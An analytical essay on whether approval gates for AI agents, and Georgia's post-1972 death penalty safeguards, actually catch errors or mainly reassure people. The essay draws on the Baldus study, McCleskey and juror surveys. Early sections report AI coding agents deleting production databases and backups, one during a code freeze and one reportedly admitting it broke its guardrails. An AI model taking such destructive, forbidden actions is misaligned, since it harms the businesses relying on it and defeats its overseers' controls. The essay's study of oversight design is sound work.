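# Do Procedural Safeguards on Irreversible AI Actions Prevent Errors or Only Make the Actions Acceptable?

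## The question and how it can be tested

Organisations that let artificial intelligence (AI) act on its own usually add a safeguard before the most important actions. A coding assistant waits for its user to click "approve", and an officer signs off on a target that software has suggested. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Designers expect these safeguards to stop mistakes, but they may mainly reassure the people involved while mistakes go through much as before. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and it matters most when a mistake cannot be undone.

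In April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The database held live data that the company's customers, car rental businesses, depended on, and the outage lasted 30 hours. The agent, which ran in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had misinterpreted a routine task, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Jer Crane, the founder, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the hosting company Railway kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data, and that a single command could wipe both without confirmation. The seemingly obvious remedy is a confirmation step, which would have saved the database only if the person at the keyboard had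 rejected the deletion.

An irreversible action is one whose harm nobody can undo, or can undo only with great difficulty or expense. The definition includes difficulty and expense because the same command can be a nuisance or a disaster, depending on the circumstances. After an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database, Railway's chief executive helped restore the data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes a similar deletion at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Amazon's cloud service restored that data within 24 hours after the owner paid for faster support. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The backup system had failed, and the editors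 had to start again from the raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" and not AI. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates harms on a scale, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code, all of which are less severe than an execution.

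A procedural safeguard is a required step before an action, such as a checklist, an approval or a review, that does not itself forbid any particular outcome. An approval gate, for example, holds an action until a person or a program allows it. A "code freeze", under which nobody may change the live system, is a prohibition instead. Prohibitions can also fail. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, along with the records of more than 1,200 executives.

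In an AI agent, the gate sits between the language model's request for an action and the program that carries it out. The model itself only produces text. Given a task and a list of tools, it writes a request that names one tool and how to use it, for example a command to delete a folder. An ordinary program carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next request. This cycle repeats until the task is done, often hundreds of times. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the earlier default in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which showed the user a permission prompt asking for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In those sessions, a classifier, a model that sorts requests into safe and risky ones, now takes the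 user's place unless the user switches back to prompts. A gate controls only the requests that pass through it, and if it lets a bad one through, the agent's passwords and access rights determine how much damage is possible.

American courts have had procedural safeguards on an irreversible action, execution, for much longer. In a capital case, where the death penalty is possible, a trial first settles guilt. If the defendant is convicted, a separate sentencing hearing follows, where jurors in most states weigh what makes the crime worse against what speaks for mercy, and choose between death and (almost everywhere) life without parole. On direct appeal, a higher state court checks the trial record for legal errors. In post-conviction review, or habeas corpus, the prisoner can go to state court and then federal court to raise matters outside the trial record, such as a defence lawyer's failure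 to investigate. Federal judges must defer to the state courts, accepting an earlier decision unless it is clearly unreasonable, and Congress tightened the limits on their review in 1996. Finally, a governor or a board can grant clemency and spare the prisoner's life.

### Constraint and legitimation

A safeguard constrains if fewer wrong actions go through with it than without it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) apply much the same test to human oversight of AI, judging it effective to the extent that it makes harms rarer and less severe. They also warn that bad design can create an illusion of control, where overseers are held responsible but have no real power to prevent harm.

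Legitimation makes people think a practice is more justified than its results warrant. The concept comes from Carol and Jordan Steiker, law professors at Harvard and the University of Texas who openly oppose the death penalty. In a 1995 article, *Sober Second Thoughts*, they argued that the Supreme Court's rules for capital sentencing looked demanding but changed little. In a 2002 essay, *Should Abolitionists Support Legislative "Reform" of the Death Penalty?*, they follow the sociologist Max Weber and the Marxist thinker Antonio Gramsci in using the term to refer to "a false or exaggerated belief in the fairness of the entire system". They distinguish this from two other senses of "legitimate", to authorise formally and to supply a good reason.

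In the 1995 account, such belief has effects at three levels. Jurors, prosecutors, judges and governors can do their part more easily if they trust the rules or the next reviewer to prevent a wrongful death. The belief also affects how the public sees the death penalty. It can even affect how the public sees the whole social order, since a state that takes visible care over its harshest punishment may gain credit for everything else it enforces.

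As evidence for the claim about insiders, the Steikers cite clemency. Between 1960 and 1970 the United States executed 261 people and spared 204 by clemency. Between 1985 and 1995, with the Court's rules in place, it executed 281 and spared 20. Governors may have granted clemency less often because they believed the courts had already done the checking, or because they feared looking soft on crime. The figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. The claim about the social order is even harder to test, and little of the evidence on AI or on courts addresses it.

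A safeguard can both constrain a practice and legitimate it. The Steikers allow that a reform can make a practice fairer and, for that reason, leave people more comfortable with it than they would otherwise be, an effect they prefer to call "entrenchment". A gate does both if it stops a quarter of all errors while everybody in the office believes that it stops nearly all of them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) similarly argues that such policies give a false sense of security. So we need to know both whether a safeguard catches errors and what people do because they trust it.

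### The arithmetic of a gate

Suppose that N actions reach a gate and that a share p of them is wrong. The gate's catch rate, d, is the share of those wrong actions that it stops. The number of wrong actions that pass is then

N × p × (1 − d)

If AI agents take 1,000 actions and 2% are wrong, 20 errors go through without a gate. A gate that catches 25% of the errors reduces that to 15. But suppose the gate also makes everybody feel safer, so the organisation lets its agents take 1,500 actions instead of 1,000. The gate still catches 25% of the errors, but 22.5 now go through, more than the 20 without a gate.

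A gate breaks even when N × p, the number of wrong actions arriving at it, grows by a factor of 1/(1 − d), and it does net harm beyond that point. At a catch rate of 25%, that factor is 1.33. The table shows, for an error share of 2%, how the room for growth rises from very little with weak gates to a great deal with strong ones.

| Catch rate | Errors that pass, per 1,000 actions | Growth in actions that cancels the benefit |
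|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 11% |
| 25% | 15 | 33% |
| 50% | 10 | 100% |
| 90% | 2 | 900% |

Growth on the scale of the upper rows is plausible. Anthropic reports that on team and enterprise plans, users who let the classifier approve actions submit about 25% more code changes than other users. Some of that difference may exist only because the busiest programmers switched first. But if the switch caused all of it, and errors rose in proportion, the increase would cancel the whole benefit of any gate that catches fewer than 20% of errors.

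The formula treats all errors as equally bad, so a gate that stops ten trivial mistakes and misses one catastrophe scores well. It also ignores any good that the extra 500 actions do. An organisation could reasonably accept 22.5 errors instead of 20 to get 50% more work done if the errors can be repaired, but this is harder to defend when the actions are irreversible.

Reassurance can also change the other terms. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, lowers d. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites research in which people relied too much on automated outputs and missed the errors in them, but also cases in which human operators caught a machine's mistakes. Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to take less care when others share the decision or will check it. It can raise p, because whoever prepares the action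 prepares it less carefully, and it can lower the catch rate of every reviewer in a chain. One reviewer who catches half of 20 errors lets 10 through. If two reviewers check in sequence and each relaxes to a catch rate of 25% because the other is there, 11.25 get through, slightly more than with one reviewer.

N can also shrink. In 1995 the Steikers expected the Court's rules to help sustain the death penalty. In *Entrenchment and/or Destabilization?* (Steiker and Steiker, 2012), they concluded that the same rules had since helped to undermine it, mostly by making capital cases slow, uncertain and very expensive. New death sentences fell from 151 in 2003 to 21 in 2022, according to *Capital Punishment at a Constitutional Crossroads* (Steiker and Steiker, 2026). A safeguard with a low catch rate can therefore still reduce harm by being so burdensome that people attempt the action less often.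 This is awkward for designers of AI gates, who generally try to keep that burden as small as possible.

### What counts as evidence

An approval rate is the figure organisations most often have, but alone it proves almost nothing about how many errors a safeguard catches. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which means they refuse 30 in every 1,000. If 20 of those 1,000 actions were wrong, the refusals could include all of them or none, so the catch rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%. Anthropic takes the approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, which is plausible but needs other evidence. An approval rate does set a ceiling on the catch rate when errors outnumber refusals. If 50 of the 1,000 actions were wrong, 30 refusals could have caught at most 60% of them. Calculating that ceiling requires knowing p, the share of actions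 that are wrong.

A reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that a reviewer overturns, has the same weakness. A court that overturns many sentences may be thorough, may be hostile to the penalty, or may be reviewing unusually bad trials.

Press reports called the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on US government requests to spy on people, a rubber stamp because it approved more than 99% of applications. Walton (2013), writing to the Senate as the court's presiding judge, replied that the figure covered only final applications and did not reflect those the government had altered or withdrawn, often after a hint that a judge would refuse. Over three months in 2013, the court's inquiries or action led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters. Another judge of the court, James Boasberg, has put the share at about one in five, according to Law360. By comparison,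 judges refused only five of 13,593 ordinary wiretap applications between 2008 and 2012, as Lawfare pointed out. A 99% approval rate is therefore compatible with a good deal of scrutiny. But the 24.4% doesn't measure how often the court caught errors, because judges can demand changes to sound applications and miss false statements in others.

Finding the errors required re-examining the files. Lawfare explains that since 2001, FBI rules known as the Woods Procedures have required a supporting document for every factual claim in a surveillance application, and both the case agent and a supervisor must certify that the file is complete. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2021) re-examined 29 applications and found lapses in every one, more than 400 in all, including four inaccuracies that the department considered material. Lawfare stressed that most of the mistakes were technical and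 that none affected a ruling. The two certifications clearly did not ensure that the files were complete, though the audit is fairly reassuring about how much harm resulted.

An audit of this kind can only find errors that leave a trace. Planting errors avoids this problem. The tester inserts actions known to be wrong among the real ones and counts how often the gate stops them, which measures d directly. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. People in a study may behave differently from people at work, whose own data is at stake. A fair test must also count the correct actions that the gate blocks, since a gate that blocks everything catches every error but is useless. Planted errors don't measure N, because the tester decides how many actions there are.

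Random assignment can measure a safeguard's effect on total harm, including harm from any extra use the safeguard encourages. A lottery decides which teams or hospitals receive the safeguard, and researchers count the total harm in both groups. The trial must run long enough and leave people free to do more. No state will assign its death penalty procedures by lottery, though. Where a rule changes for everyone on one date, a before-and-after comparison may be the best available, but other things change too. Support for the death penalty in American polls was lowest in 1966 and highest in 1994, which fits the rise in crime about as well as it fits the idea that the courts reassured the public. Steiker and Steiker raise this objection to their own argument. They answer that the fit with crime rates is loose and that opponents of the penalty nearly always mention unreliability and the risk of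 executing the innocent, but they concede that the share due to legitimation is hard to isolate or quantify.

Testing for legitimation is difficult partly because it requires measuring both what a safeguard achieves and what people think it achieves, and studies of gates rarely measure the second. People may also underestimate what a safeguard achieves. In 2002, with wrongful convictions in the news, the Steikers suspected that many Americans had come to underrate the system's reliability and would be surprised to learn that none of the death row prisoners cleared by DNA evidence had been executed.

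## Georgia's death penalty law after 1972

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the United States Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the death sentences of three men, and in effect those of more than 600 other prisoners. Juries at the time chose between death and prison with almost no legal guidance, usually without a separate hearing on punishment. Each of the five justices in the majority wrote his own opinion. William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall rejected capital punishment altogether, but the other three objected to how it worked in practice. Potter Stewart compared receiving a death sentence to being struck by lightning. Byron White saw no meaningful basis for distinguishing the few defendants who were sentenced to death from the many who were not.

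The error that worried Stewart and White was a death sentence based on chance or prejudice rather than the crime. Nobody can reliably identify such a sentence from its case file alone, because the defendant may well be guilty of a terrible murder. Detecting one usually requires comparing many cases, so statistics matter more here than in disputes about innocence.

Within four years, 35 states had passed new death penalty laws. Some made death automatic for certain crimes, and in 1976 the Court rejected those because they left no room for mercy. On the same day, in *Gregg v. Georgia*, it approved Georgia's new law, which left the choice of sentence to the jury and added three safeguards. The first was a separate sentencing hearing, now standard in capital cases. The second required the prosecution to prove at that hearing at least one aggravating circumstance, a fact from a statutory list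 that makes a murder eligible for death. The third required the Supreme Court of Georgia to review every death sentence and compare it with the sentences in similar cases, with the help of a report from the trial judge.

The law still set no standard for two major decisions. In practice, Georgia courts held a sentencing hearing only if the prosecutor asked for death, and prosecutors were free to decide whether to ask. Jurors who had found one aggravating circumstance could then weigh all the evidence as they liked and choose life for any reason. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), states must set rational criteria for who is eligible for death, but they cannot stop a jury from considering anything relevant that might lead it to spare the defendant. One Georgia jury could therefore spare a defendant while another condemned someone equally guilty, and only the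 comparison with similar cases could correct the result.

### How much the list narrowed

Georgia recognises only one degree of murder, so the law relied entirely on a list of ten aggravating circumstances to separate the worst murders from the rest. Some items are narrow, such as killing a police officer on duty or killing after an escape from custody. Others are common features of murder, such as killing for money, during another serious crime like burglary, or in a way that is "outrageously or wantonly vile, horrible, or inhuman".

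Such a list gets broader with every item, because a murder has to match only one. Suppose a list has ten independent items that each cover 15% of murders. The chance that a murder matches none of them is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%, so about 80% of murders are eligible for the death penalty even though each item looks selective on its own. Real items overlap, which lowers the total, but some cover far more than 15% of murders.

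Researchers who have counted eligible murders report shares at least this high. The law professors David Baldus and Charles Pulaski and the statistician George Woodworth found that 86% of people convicted of murder in Georgia in the five years after the reform were eligible for the death penalty. In Colorado, Justin Marceau, Sam Kamin and Wanda Foglia found that about 92% of first-degree murders between 1999 and 2010 were eligible, although prosecutors initially sought death in only 3% of them. In *Hidalgo v. Arizona* (2018), Justice Stephen Breyer described evidence that 856 of 866 first-degree murder cases in Arizona's largest county had at least one aggravating circumstance. These figures are not fully comparable, because first-degree murders are already the more serious killings. Researchers also judge eligibility from files, and a prosecutor might fail to prove in court what a file suggests.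 But even after allowing generously for these problems, most murders are eligible. The few that a list excludes are probably ones for which juries would rarely have chosen death anyway.

In *Godfrey v. Georgia* (1980), the Court tried to narrow the vaguest item on Georgia's list. Robert Godfrey had shot his estranged wife and her mother, killing both instantly. The prosecutor acknowledged that the case involved no torture, and the jury based both death sentences solely on the "outrageously or wantonly vile" item. The Supreme Court of Georgia upheld the sentences, but the US Supreme Court reversed, six to three, because an ordinary person could describe almost any murder in those words. But narrowing one item does little for a defendant whose crime fits another. Godfrey had killed two people, which also seems to fit the item on murder during another capital felony, and in 1981 a second jury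 sentenced him to death. Federal courts later set that sentence aside, and he received life imprisonment.

### The Baldus study

Baldus, Pulaski and Woodworth also produced the best evidence on whether the new law changed who received a death sentence. They ran two linked studies of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. One compared sentencing before and after the reform. The other followed cases from indictment to sentence, so it covered prosecutors' decisions as well as juries'. For each case, they used official records to fill in a long questionnaire about the crime, the defendant and the victim. They then controlled for 230 nonracial variables that might explain the sentences.

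The raw figures, as the U.S. Supreme Court later set them out, differed enormously by the race of the victim.

| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Death sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, black victim | 15% | 1% |

Death sentences were given to 11% of defendants in cases with white victims and 1% in cases with black victims. Black defendants were sentenced to death less often than white defendants, 4% against 7%, because most of them were accused of killing black people, not because they were treated leniently. The rate for black defendants was 22% when the victim was white and 1% when the victim was black, so the 4% average implies that only about one in seven had a white victim.

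Raw rates can also mislead in the other direction. Killings of white people may have been worse on average, for instance because more of them happened during robberies. The researchers therefore used regression, which estimates how much one factor matters when the other recorded factors are equal. In a model with 39 nonracial variables, having a white victim multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3, while being a black defendant multiplied them by only 1.1.

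The Court's opinion describes the 4.3 as "times as likely", but the figure refers to odds, the chance of a death sentence divided by the chance of any other outcome. The difference hardly matters when death sentences are very rare, but it does when they are more common. For example, a 20% chance of a death sentence means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.3 gives 4.3 to 4, or a chance of about 52%, which is 2.6 times as high as 20%.

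The disparity varied with the severity of the murder. Baldus sorted the cases into eight levels of severity and testified that race effects disappeared among the most extreme murders, where nearly everyone agreed on death. They were strongest in the middle range, where prosecutors and jurors had a real choice. There, 34.4% of the cases with white victims ended in a death sentence, compared with 14.4% of those with black victims. At the rate for black victims, about 20 fewer defendants would have been sentenced to death out of every 100 midrange cases with white victims, but nobody can identify which 20. Equal treatment would not necessarily have saved them, since a state could also close the gap by imposing more death sentences for killing black victims.

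In *Equal Justice and the Death Penalty* (1990), the same researchers compared these results with Georgia's record before *Furman*. Under the old law, black defendants had fared worse than white defendants in similar cases, but after the reform that disparity largely disappeared from the statewide figures. Death sentences also went more consistently to the more serious murders, though a sizeable minority still went to people whose crimes usually led to life imprisonment. The disparity by race of victim persisted. The reform may well have constrained sentencing to some degree, so the claim that it changed nothing is too strong. But some of the improvement may have had other causes, because Georgia was changing in other ways during the 1970s, probably including who sat on its juries.

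Other researchers have found the same pattern. In 1990, the US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reviewed 28 studies of race and capital sentencing. In 82% of them, the race of the victim influenced who was charged with a capital crime or sentenced to death.

Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau followed the defendants in the Baldus study to the end of the legal process. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*, those who had killed white people were executed at 17 times the rate of those who had killed black people. The raw disparity in death sentences had been in the same direction and about eightfold, calculated from unrounded rates, so the years of review after sentencing didn't remove it. The evidence that review doubled the disparity is much weaker, because the 17-fold figure compares 22 executions in cases with white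 victims with only two in cases with black victims. A third execution in the smaller group would have lowered the figure to about 11. It also isn't adjusted for the severity of the crimes.

### McCleskey v. Kemp

The Baldus study reached the Supreme Court through the case of Warren McCleskey, a black man whom a Georgia jury had convicted of killing a white police officer during a 1978 furniture store robbery. The jury found two aggravating circumstances, the armed robbery and the killing of an officer on duty. McCleskey presented no mitigating evidence at the sentencing hearing, so that safeguard gave the jurors little reason to spare him. After losing in the state courts, he argued in federal court that the study showed his sentence was unconstitutional.

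The trial judge held a long hearing and rejected the study. He found that the questionnaires could not capture just how bad a crime was. The researchers often did not know whether a penalty hearing had taken place, which weakened their figures on prosecutors' decisions. In some cases they also lacked information on plea offers, witnesses' credibility or the victim's race. He objected to how they treated unknown values and to the close correlation between race and many other variables. Even the largest model accounted for less than half of the variation in sentences.

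Some of these objections are weaker than they sound. Missing information would create a false effect of race mainly if the gaps were related to both the victim's race and the sentence. The researchers repeated their analysis with the unknown values coded differently, and the effect of the victim's race remained. Correlation between variables makes an estimate less precise, which tends to hide a real effect rather than create a false one. And if 230 facts about the cases explain less than half of the variation in sentences, the sentences may have been partly arbitrary, which was the original complaint in *Furman*.

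The objection about unrecorded facts is harder to answer, since no study can measure everything a jury sees. But researchers can calculate how large the effect of such a fact would have to be, using a rule the statistician Jerome Cornfield worked out in 1959 during the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. In the midrange cases, the death sentencing rate was 2.4 times as high for white victims as for black victims. To explain this whole gap, a single hidden factor would have to be at least 2.4 times as common in the cases with white victims and multiply the chance of a death sentence by at least 2.4. The credibility of witnesses could hardly differ that much between cases of similar severity, though several unrecorded factors together might explain part of the gap.

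These objections did not decide the case. As *All Bathwater, No Baby* (Bandes, 2018) points out, the Supreme Court accepted the study's findings for the sake of argument. It still ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four. Under the guarantee of equal protection, he had to prove that the people who decided his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, and statewide statistics could not prove that. Under the ban on cruel and unusual punishment, the majority held that the study showed at most a discrepancy that appeared to correlate with race, not a major defect in the system. It considered the constitutional guarantees satisfied when a state has "surrounded" its procedure "with safeguards to make it as fair as possible".

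McCleskey had offered evidence that the safeguards were not producing even-handed results, and the majority replied by pointing to the safeguards. Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the opinion, also argued that any system that relies on juries' judgement will show some unexplained patterns, and that such judgement often benefits defendants. He feared that McCleskey's argument would extend to every other criminal penalty and to many groups besides racial minorities, and he thought legislatures were better placed to deal with it. But if a state can answer evidence of unequal results by describing its procedures, it has little legal reason to find out whether those procedures work. Georgia executed McCleskey in 1991, the same year Powell told his biographer that he would change his vote in the case.

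### The comparison with similar cases

Only one of Georgia's three safeguards, the state supreme court's comparison of sentences, dealt directly with the kind of unevenness that Baldus measured. The justices in *Gregg* had expected this comparison to catch death sentences for types of murder that juries no longer generally punished with death. In 1983, the Supreme Court of Georgia assured the justices that it compared each death sentence with similar cases, whether or not those cases had ended in a death sentence.

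A year later, in *Pulley v. Harris*, the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require such a comparison for every death sentence. Georgia law still required it, but Georgia's court began to carry it out differently, according to Justice John Paul Stevens, who had written the main opinion in *Gregg* with two other justices. In *Walker v. Georgia*, Stevens (2008) cited a survey of 55 capital cases that the Georgia court reviewed between 1994 and 2004. In every one, the court had relied only on other cases that ended in a death sentence.

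Artemus Walker, a black man, was sentenced to death for killing a white man, whom he stabbed 12 times during a robbery in 1999. The Georgia court compared his case with others in a single sentence of its opinion. An appendix listed 21 cases in which juries had imposed death, but did not describe their facts. Stevens called this review "utterly perfunctory". In almost 30% of the 21 cases, the defendant had killed two people, whereas Walker had killed one. Stevens also named six similar murders for which juries had chosen life imprisonment, and four for which prosecutors had not sought death. The trial judge's report, which Georgia law requires in every capital case, was also missing, and the state court had not insisted on it.

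A list of 21 death sentences doesn't show how many similar cases juries decided in total. If juries had dealt with 25 murders like Walker's, death would be the normal punishment, but if they had dealt with 500, it would be rare and the comparison should raise doubts. A court that looks only at the 21 can't tell which is true. A few old death sentences are therefore enough to make the next one look normal, however many juries have since chosen life.

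Justice Clarence Thomas disagreed with nearly all of this. In *Walker v. Georgia*, Thomas (2008) argued that the Constitution doesn't require states to compare cases at all, so a state that chooses to do so cannot violate the Constitution by keeping the comparison brief. The Georgia court's comparison in McCleskey's case had also been brief, listing only 13 cases, and the Supreme Court had found no fault with it. Thomas also doubted that the practice had changed. He noted that judges may consider cases they don't cite, and that the Georgia court had discussed the life sentence of Walker's accomplice. Stevens answered that the accomplice had an intellectual disability that ruled out a death sentence, so the accomplice's case was not a useful comparison.

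Thomas has the stronger position on what the law required, at least under the Court's precedents, but Stevens has the better evidence on the facts. It is unlikely that the Georgia judges considered life sentences in all 55 cases and never found one worth citing. The Court did not rule on the dispute because it declined to hear the case. Stevens himself accepted that Walker had failed to raise the issue in the state courts, which was a legitimate ground for declining.

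Georgia's statute kept the requirement to compare cases throughout these changes. Anyone reading only the statute would have concluded that Georgia still checked each death sentence against the general practice of its juries. But the review had become much less informative, and none of the other safeguards made that check.

### Process and outcomes

Much of this supports Steiker and Steiker's 1995 conclusion that the Court's rules looked demanding but changed little. The Court regulated sentencing procedures but rarely outcomes. It required states to narrow the class of murders eligible for the death penalty, through a list of aggravating circumstances or some other means, without limiting the share that could be eligible. States also had to let jurors hear the case for mercy, but no rule required jurors to treat similar defendants alike. After *McCleskey*, even a large racial disparity in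 a state's death sentences was not enough to overturn one of them.

In a review of the Steikers' later book, *Courting Death*, Bandes reports broad agreement among scholars that this attempt to guide juries has failed. She attributes the failure partly to a conflict between the Court's aims, since consistency requires limits on jurors' discretion, while individual treatment requires that jurors remain free to respond to the particular defendant. Georgia's law tried to provide both by limiting which murders were eligible for the death penalty and leaving jurors free in the final choice of sentence. But the limits excluded few murders, and the racial disparity was largest in that final choice.

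*Legitimating Death* (Bilionis, 1993), published two years before the Steikers' article, makes the strongest case for the Court. It argues that the Court's death penalty decisions followed a coherent and familiar constitutional method. In Bilionis's account, the justices agreed that the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments, sets real standards for capital punishment and that federal judges must help enforce them. But the justices used that power sparingly because they also had to consider the proper roles of the states and legislatures and the limits of what courts can do well. On this view, a ruling that does not police results may reflect a judgement about who should, rather than indifference.

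Bilionis explains why the Court stopped where it did, which is a good answer to the charge that the decisions made no sense. It is a weaker answer to the Steikers' charge that the rules changed little, because a court can have respectable reasons for restraint and still leave sentencing much as it was. Baldus measured the disparity that remained. Whether restraint was the right choice depends largely on whether anyone else took up the problem.

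North Carolina's Racial Justice Act of 2009 allowed prisoners to challenge a death sentence with the kind of statistics that had failed in *McCleskey*. This made the validity of a sentence depend on results as well as procedure. In 2012, a judge changed four death sentences to life imprisonment under the act. The legislature repealed it in 2013.

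## Jurors who believe that others will check

A weak later check, like Georgia's comparison of sentences, may cause errors as well as miss them, because people who count on it may make the first decision less carefully. The leading American case on this danger is the Supreme Court's *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985).

Bobby Caldwell shot and killed the owner of a grocery store while robbing it. At the sentencing hearing, his lawyers asked for mercy and told the jurors that his life was in their hands. The prosecutor called this unfair, because the defence knew that "your decision is not the final decision" and "Your job is reviewable". When the defence objected, the judge told the jurors that review was automatic. They sentenced Caldwell to death. On review, the Mississippi Supreme Court split four to four, which left the sentence standing.

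The US Supreme Court vacated the death sentence by five votes to three. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion explained that an appeal court cannot take over the jury's decision, because the court works from a written record, presumes that the jury was right and has no power to show mercy. A jury with doubts might still choose death to "send a message", expecting the judges to correct any mistake. Only death sentences went to automatic review, so a juror who wanted to pass the decision on could do so only by voting for death. The prospect of an appeal could also help persuade reluctant jurors on a divided jury to give in.

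The majority reversed without proof that the remarks had changed the sentence, because it could not say that they had no effect. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, doubted that they had any. The prosecutor had gone on to tell the jurors that finding the facts was their job alone, and Rehnquist found it hard to believe that people at the centre of so much attention thought their decision was unimportant.

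Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote made the majority, objected mainly to the inaccuracy. Mississippi's court could overturn a death verdict only on narrow grounds, such as the verdict being against "the overwhelming weight of the evidence", and jurors could hardly know that. She would have let states tell juries about appeals if they also explained how limited the appeals were. Hoffmann, a law professor, later proposed extending the ban on misleading jurors into a positive duty. The ban alone does not correct jurors who arrive believing that somebody else will decide.

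### What jurors said afterwards

The Capital Jury Project, which began in 1990, asked former capital jurors how they had reached their decisions. In each state, the researchers chose roughly equal numbers of trials that had ended in a death sentence and in a lesser sentence, usually life imprisonment, and aimed to interview four jurors from each trial for three to four hours (Bowers, *The Capital Jury Project*, 1995). The project eventually covered 1,198 jurors in 14 states (Foglia, 2024). The early results below come from 684 of the interviews, in Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Kentucky, North Carolina and South Carolina.

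One question directly addressed the issue in *Caldwell* by asking jurors who they had thought was responsible for whether the defendant lived or died.

| Answer | All jurors | Death cases | Life cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly the jury's | 27.2% | 23.6% | 31.2% |
| Mostly the jury's, unless judges overrule it | 29.9% | 32.4% | 26.8% |
| Partly the jury's, partly the reviewing judges' | 24.3% | 26.4% | 22.1% |
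| Mostly the judges', who make the final decision | 18.6% | 17.6% | 19.9% |

Bowers concludes that nearly three-quarters of jurors thought they shared the responsibility with judges. That is somewhat too strong, because the second answer fairly describes the law. The last two answers, which 43% of jurors chose, are more worrying. Even some of these jurors were right, since trial judges in Alabama and Florida could override the jury's choice of sentence.

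The comparison between death and life cases gives *Caldwell* only weak support. If trust in later review pushed juries towards death, the last two answers should be clearly more common in death cases, but the totals are 44% and 42%. The larger difference is in the first row, where jurors in life cases were 7.6 percentage points more likely to take full responsibility. That gap could be partly chance, especially as jurors from the same trial are not independent. It could also arise after the trial, because someone who has voted for an execution has more reason to remember the decision as shared.

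There is better evidence that a later check reduces jurors' sense of responsibility. The interviewers also asked jurors to rank five options by responsibility for the punishment. In Alabama and Florida, where the judge could overrule the jury, about 10% ranked the jury or the individual juror first, compared with about 17% in the other five states. Jurors seem to have noticed whether their decision was final, but the states differ in other ways, and jurors who feel less responsible don't necessarily decide carelessly.

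About half the jurors had also chosen a sentence before the sentencing hearing began, with 30% favouring death and 21% favouring life. Nearly two-thirds of those who had chosen were "absolutely convinced". They had not yet heard the evidence for mercy or the judge's instructions on how to weigh it, so the separate hearing that the Court had approved in 1976 came too late to guide their first judgement. These figures may be too high, because people often remember having known all along what they later decided.

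### Rules that seem to make the decision

In *Deregulating Death* (1983), the law professor Robert Weisberg argued that sentencing rules can weaken jurors' sense of responsibility even when no one will review their decision. As Bowers summarises the argument, the rules do little to guide jurors but look like an authoritative formula that produces the correct punishment. A juror who finds an aggravating circumstance and weighs it as instructed can then feel that the law chose death. The prosecutor in Caldwell's case offered the jurors this comfort when he thanked God that they had "a set of rules and regulations like they do in a football game". Rehnquist quoted the passage as evidence that the jurors knew how important their role was, but on Weisberg's account the remark would have made the choice feel less like their own.

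The jurors' rankings fit Weisberg's argument better than the fear that jurors rely on appeals. Asked who was most responsible for the punishment, 46% named the defendant, 34% the law, 15% the jury or the individual juror, and fewer than 5% the judge. Almost three-quarters put the law first or second. However, the list did not include the appeal courts, so the rankings can't directly compare trust in rules with trust in later review.

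Many jurors also thought the rules left them no choice. After hearing the judge's instructions, 41% believed the law required a death sentence if the crime was heinous, vile or depraved, and 32% believed it did if the defendant would be dangerous in the future. No state in the sample had such a rule. Since 80% thought the evidence had proved the crime was heinous, at least 21% of jurors must have believed both that it was heinous and that the law therefore required death, and so felt bound to vote for it. If the two beliefs were unrelated, the figure would be about 33%.

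The instructions were supposed to make the choice more careful, so this is a serious failure of a procedural safeguard. But the misunderstanding may not have caused the votes. Three-quarters of jurors agreed that the instructions simply provided a framework for a decision most of them had already made, and Bowers suggests that some jurors may have interpreted the instructions to suit that decision. In that case, the rules would have made jurors more comfortable without changing many sentences. The project also has no comparison group of jurors from before 1972, who chose between life and death with almost no rules. Those jurors may also have held someone else responsible, most obviously the defendant.

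### Governors and clemency

A governor considers clemency after the courts have ruled, and so can rely on checks that have already happened. Clemency has almost disappeared in the states that execute most. *Capital Clemency in the Age of Constitutional Regulation* (Steiker and Steiker, 2024) reports that Texas commuted 92 death sentences and carried out 361 executions between 1923 and 1972, sparing about one in five. Since 1976 it has commuted three and executed 586, sparing about one in 200. Florida used to spare nearly a quarter of condemned prisoners and North Carolina more than a third. The three states together have spared about one in fifty since 1976. National counts differ, but all show a steep fall.

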